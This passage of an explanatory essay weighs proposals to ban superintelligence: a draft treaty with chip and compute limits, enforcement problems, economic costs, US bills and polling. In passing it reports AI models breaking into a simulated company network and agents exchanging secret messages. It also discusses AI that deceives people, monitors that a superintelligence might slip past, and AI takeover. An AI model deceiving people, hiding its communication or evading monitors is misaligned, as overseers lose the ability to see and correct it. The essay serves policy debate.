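Russell's remedy is partly technical, but a company that was alone in adopting his design might lose customers to rivals whose AIs asked permission less often. So he has also looked to governments. According to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, in 2023 he and more than 1,000 others, including Elon Musk, called on AI labs to pause for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs refused. The labs did not pause.

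Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery implies that people will also die if it is delayed. About 60 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year. On the generous assumption that a superintelligence that went well would save them all, and counting only people now alive, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than roughly 0.7 percentage points. A year of safety research that cut that chance from 20% to 15% would justify waiting, but a year in which the research had stalled would not. Someone who reasons this way could therefore still support a long ban, provided that people used the time well.

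### Eight chips

Yudkowsky and Soares propose in their book that nobody should have more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The rule would not affect ordinary home computers, since eight of these chips (Nvidia's H100) cost about $250,000 in 2025. Collier notes that companies use tens of thousands of chips to train a leading model.

The book's online supplement includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which doubles the limit to 16 chips and describes its numbers as guesses. Every country would have 120 days to move all larger groups of chips to sites that a new International Superintelligence Agency could inspect. The agency would also regulate training runs based on how many arithmetic operations they used.

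| Operations in a training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Report it first; the agency may monitor or pause it | 15 days to 4 years |
| Over 10²⁴ | Forbidden, with rare exceptions | Over 4 years |

The times assume that the chips run at half their top speed of 990 trillion operations a second. Together they would then do about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 10²⁴ operations would take about 126 million seconds, or four years. The two limits therefore support each other, because someone who stayed just within the chip limit would need years to break the training limit. Someone with 1,600 hidden chips could break it in two weeks.

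The training limit is strict. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Under the treaty, people could keep using it, but nobody could train a similar model from scratch. Companies have done far larger training runs without causing a catastrophe, but Scher and colleagues argue that a strict limit is still needed because nobody knows what size is dangerous, and because better algorithms and data keep increasing what a run of any given size can produce.

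For the same reason, the treaty would restrict research. *Article VIII* covers more efficient training methods, training spread across ordinary computers, better AI chips, and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The agency would decide which of this work to ban and which to supervise. Yudkowsky and Soares think people might one day craft a safe AI instead of growing one, but the agency might block that route if it banned research on alternatives to machine learning.

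### Could anyone enforce it?

Countries have restricted dangerous technology before. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about the treaty proposal, mentions the agreements on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The speaker cites these as evidence that such restrictions are possible, not that a ban on superintelligence would be routine to negotiate.

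The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea withdrew, and all four have the bomb. The world has survived those failures, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it would survive even one superintelligence, so their treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear one it is modeled on. The draft treats a superintelligence built by a country outside the treaty as comparable in danger to "a mass thermonuclear exchange". Scher and colleagues propose starting with sanctions and similar pressure, then disrupting a forbidden project if necessary. The threat of disruption might deter cheating, but it could also start a war over a data center whose purpose was in dispute.

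Large data centers are relatively easy to find because AI chips are specialized, only a few companies can make them, and a leading model needs thousands of them. *Article V* adds that intelligence agencies probably already know where the biggest sites are. Secret research on algorithms would be much harder to detect, and Scher and colleagues rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find it.

Collier connects the chip proposals to the belief that an AI able to improve its own code would need little hardware. Someone who expects dangerous AI to keep needing enormous data centers could support a far higher limit, which would also be easier to enforce.

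The ban also needs rivals to agree. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

According to Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said much the same about slowing down. If everyone felt this way, each side would mainly need proof that the others had stopped, which inspectors could provide. But inspections are less useful if a leader thinks winning the race to superintelligence would be better than stopping it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) quotes President Donald Trump telling the United Nations that "whoever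 wins superintelligence wins". Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody would win, because the machine would kill its makers. A treaty would therefore depend on persuading leaders that the danger is real, which inspectors can't do.

### Is a ban worth its price?

Collier reports that mainstream safety organizations think the book's proposal rejects valuable work in favor of a policy that nobody could implement and that would "tank the global economy" if implemented.

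Scher and colleagues concede that under the agreement, people would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and investors would lose money. They also accept that the agreement could give authoritarian governments some opportunities, though they think the present course is worse. People could keep using existing AI, so most of the economic loss would come from giving up future improvements. That loss could still cause a severe financial shock, because investors have paid for data centers on the assumption that AI will keep improving.

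Leaving existing AI in use has become riskier since they wrote their plan. They judged it sufficient if governments adopted it in November 2025, but warned that further progress in AI could make it less effective. The plan would let people keep using existing models, which now include some that broke into Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, and a freeze on training would not remove that ability.

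The charge about safety research is only partly fair. Countries could fund research on alignment and the inner workings of models through the new agency, which could also make exceptions for safety tests. Researchers could keep studying the models they have but would not get stronger ones. That would be a serious loss if people learn from each generation of AI how to handle the next, as Collier and MacAskill expect. It would matter much less if, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, those lessons stop applying once AI is able to take over.

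Other critics think a ban is premature. In The Argument, Piper describes safety researchers who want to study AI as it grows stronger and promise to support regulation if the evidence turns out to be bad. Yudkowsky thinks this is backwards, because if you thought a plane had a 50% chance of crashing, you would ground it before having engineers test it. He and Soares also advise governments against starting with smaller steps, because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

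Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, because governments already impose strict rules on industries such as nuclear power to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a better argument for a ban than the book's title, since a reader can accept it without believing that everyone will die. It is also a reply to the demand for proof, because regulators require containment buildings without proof that a reactor will melt down, and proof that a superintelligence is dangerous might come too late to use.

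But a grave risk justifies a ban only if the ban reduces it. Suppose the chance of disaster is 10% without a ban. Suppose also that a badly enforced ban would stop the careful companies but leave a 30% chance that a reckless government would build a superintelligence in secret, and that doing so would carry a 50% chance of disaster. The ban would then raise the overall risk to 15%. Grounding a plane can't backfire like this, because no rival airline will fly the same passengers in a worse plane. Scher and colleagues insist on a halt that covers every country because they recognize this problem.

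Piper doubts that the world will give up the potential wealth from AI unless someone proves that superintelligence is possible, close and impossible to control. She thinks people could not safely wait for this proof if a lab might suddenly create superintelligence by accident, but that Yudkowsky and Soares make a poor case that this could happen. Even so, she says no company should be allowed to build superintelligence, and compares such an attempt to Microsoft running a nuclear weapons program.

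### What happened in Washington

In January 2026 Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, held up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at a hearing and recommended it. This is the clearest sign that the book reached Congress, but Sherman's concern predates it. In a speech to graduates, published by his office in *Congressman Brad Delivers UCLA Commencement, Revisits Artificial Intelligence 21 Years Later* (2026), he recalled warning another graduating class about superhuman computers in 2005. He also favors a different remedy from the book's. He thinks a pause is unlikely and wants to fund research on a "small box" that would watch a powerful AI for signs of ambition or a survival instinct. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a superintelligence to get past such a monitor.

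Other members of Congress were worried before the book came out. At a House hearing in June 2025, Jill Tokuda called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats people face, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*.

The public statement calling for a prohibition, which Russell signed, came out in October 2025, a month after the book. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to Scher and colleagues. The timing suggests that the book may have helped, but the Future of Life Institute, which issued the statement, had already called for a pause in 2023. In March 2026 Sanders cited the statement in the text of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a bill to stop the construction of data centers until Congress passed safety legislation.

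In September Sanders went further. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, proposed banning superintelligence permanently and pausing other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

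The proposed ban is broader than the one Yudkowsky and Soares want. As Sanders and Casar summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would cover any AI that matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks, not only one that far exceeds them. According to Roll Call, Casar also emphasized banning AI that shows warning signs such as the capacity to deceive people, which some existing models arguably have. The ban would also have no end date, so it fits Yampolskiy's claim that control is impossible better than Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about present methods.

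There is little direct evidence that any of the books inspired the bill. The announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, including the secret messages between OpenAI's agents, but does not mention a book. In August, Casar's office (2026) had published a letter citing the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic and demanding hearings with AI executives. The bill's wording is one possible link to the books. The book's draft treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports a very similar phrase in the bill. The bill's drafters may have read the treaty, or both texts may use language already common among people who worry about AI.

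Sanders announced the bill on September 3 and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon published his warning on September 8, so Coxon's resignation did not prompt the bill either. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's warning. Some wanted much less than a ban. Ted Lieu, for example, promoted a bipartisan bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems. This is a form of capability control and would face the problem that Russell described with his coffee-fetching robot. Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

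Cappelletti thinks the Sanders bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have endorsed it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

By early December, Congress had more moderate options. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of them law, that would each create a regulator able to block dangerous models. One would require approval before release, and another would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow. All three are closer to the regulation Russell wants than to a worldwide ban.

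### The campaign in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI lobbies for a worldwide ban on superintelligence. It reports on its website, *Superintelligent AI*, that it has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024 and that over 125 British lawmakers support its campaign. It also says it has helped people in the United States send more than 195,000 messages to their representatives. The campaign began ten months before Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared, so the book can't have started it. The figures show effort and some support, but a lawmaker who attends a briefing may not agree with it.

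On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The agreement would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham's principle rules out the kindly AI guardian that Yampolskiy describes, but it leaves open whether people could build a superintelligence that they control. ControlAI lists the prime minister's office among those it has briefed, but that is weak evidence that it influenced Burnham, because the briefing may have taken place under an earlier prime minister.

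### What the public thinks

Yudkowsky believes a ban would be more popular than the modest measures other safety groups propose. As Piper explains his view, it sounds insane to announce that AI may end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits.

Many Americans are worried about AI. Piper cites a Pew survey in which 50% were more concerned than excited about it, 10% were more excited and 38% were both. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll from September 2026 in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When the polling group AP-NORC asked about the speed of AI development, 64% chose "too fast" and 8% chose "too slowly" (*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

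These results make a slowdown look popular, but they don't test Yudkowsky's belief. A person who is "somewhat concerned" might put the risk at one in a thousand or one in three, and someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may be worried about jobs. To learn whether people want a ban, a pollster would have to ask about one and mention that it could mean giving up better medicines or confronting a country that refused to join.
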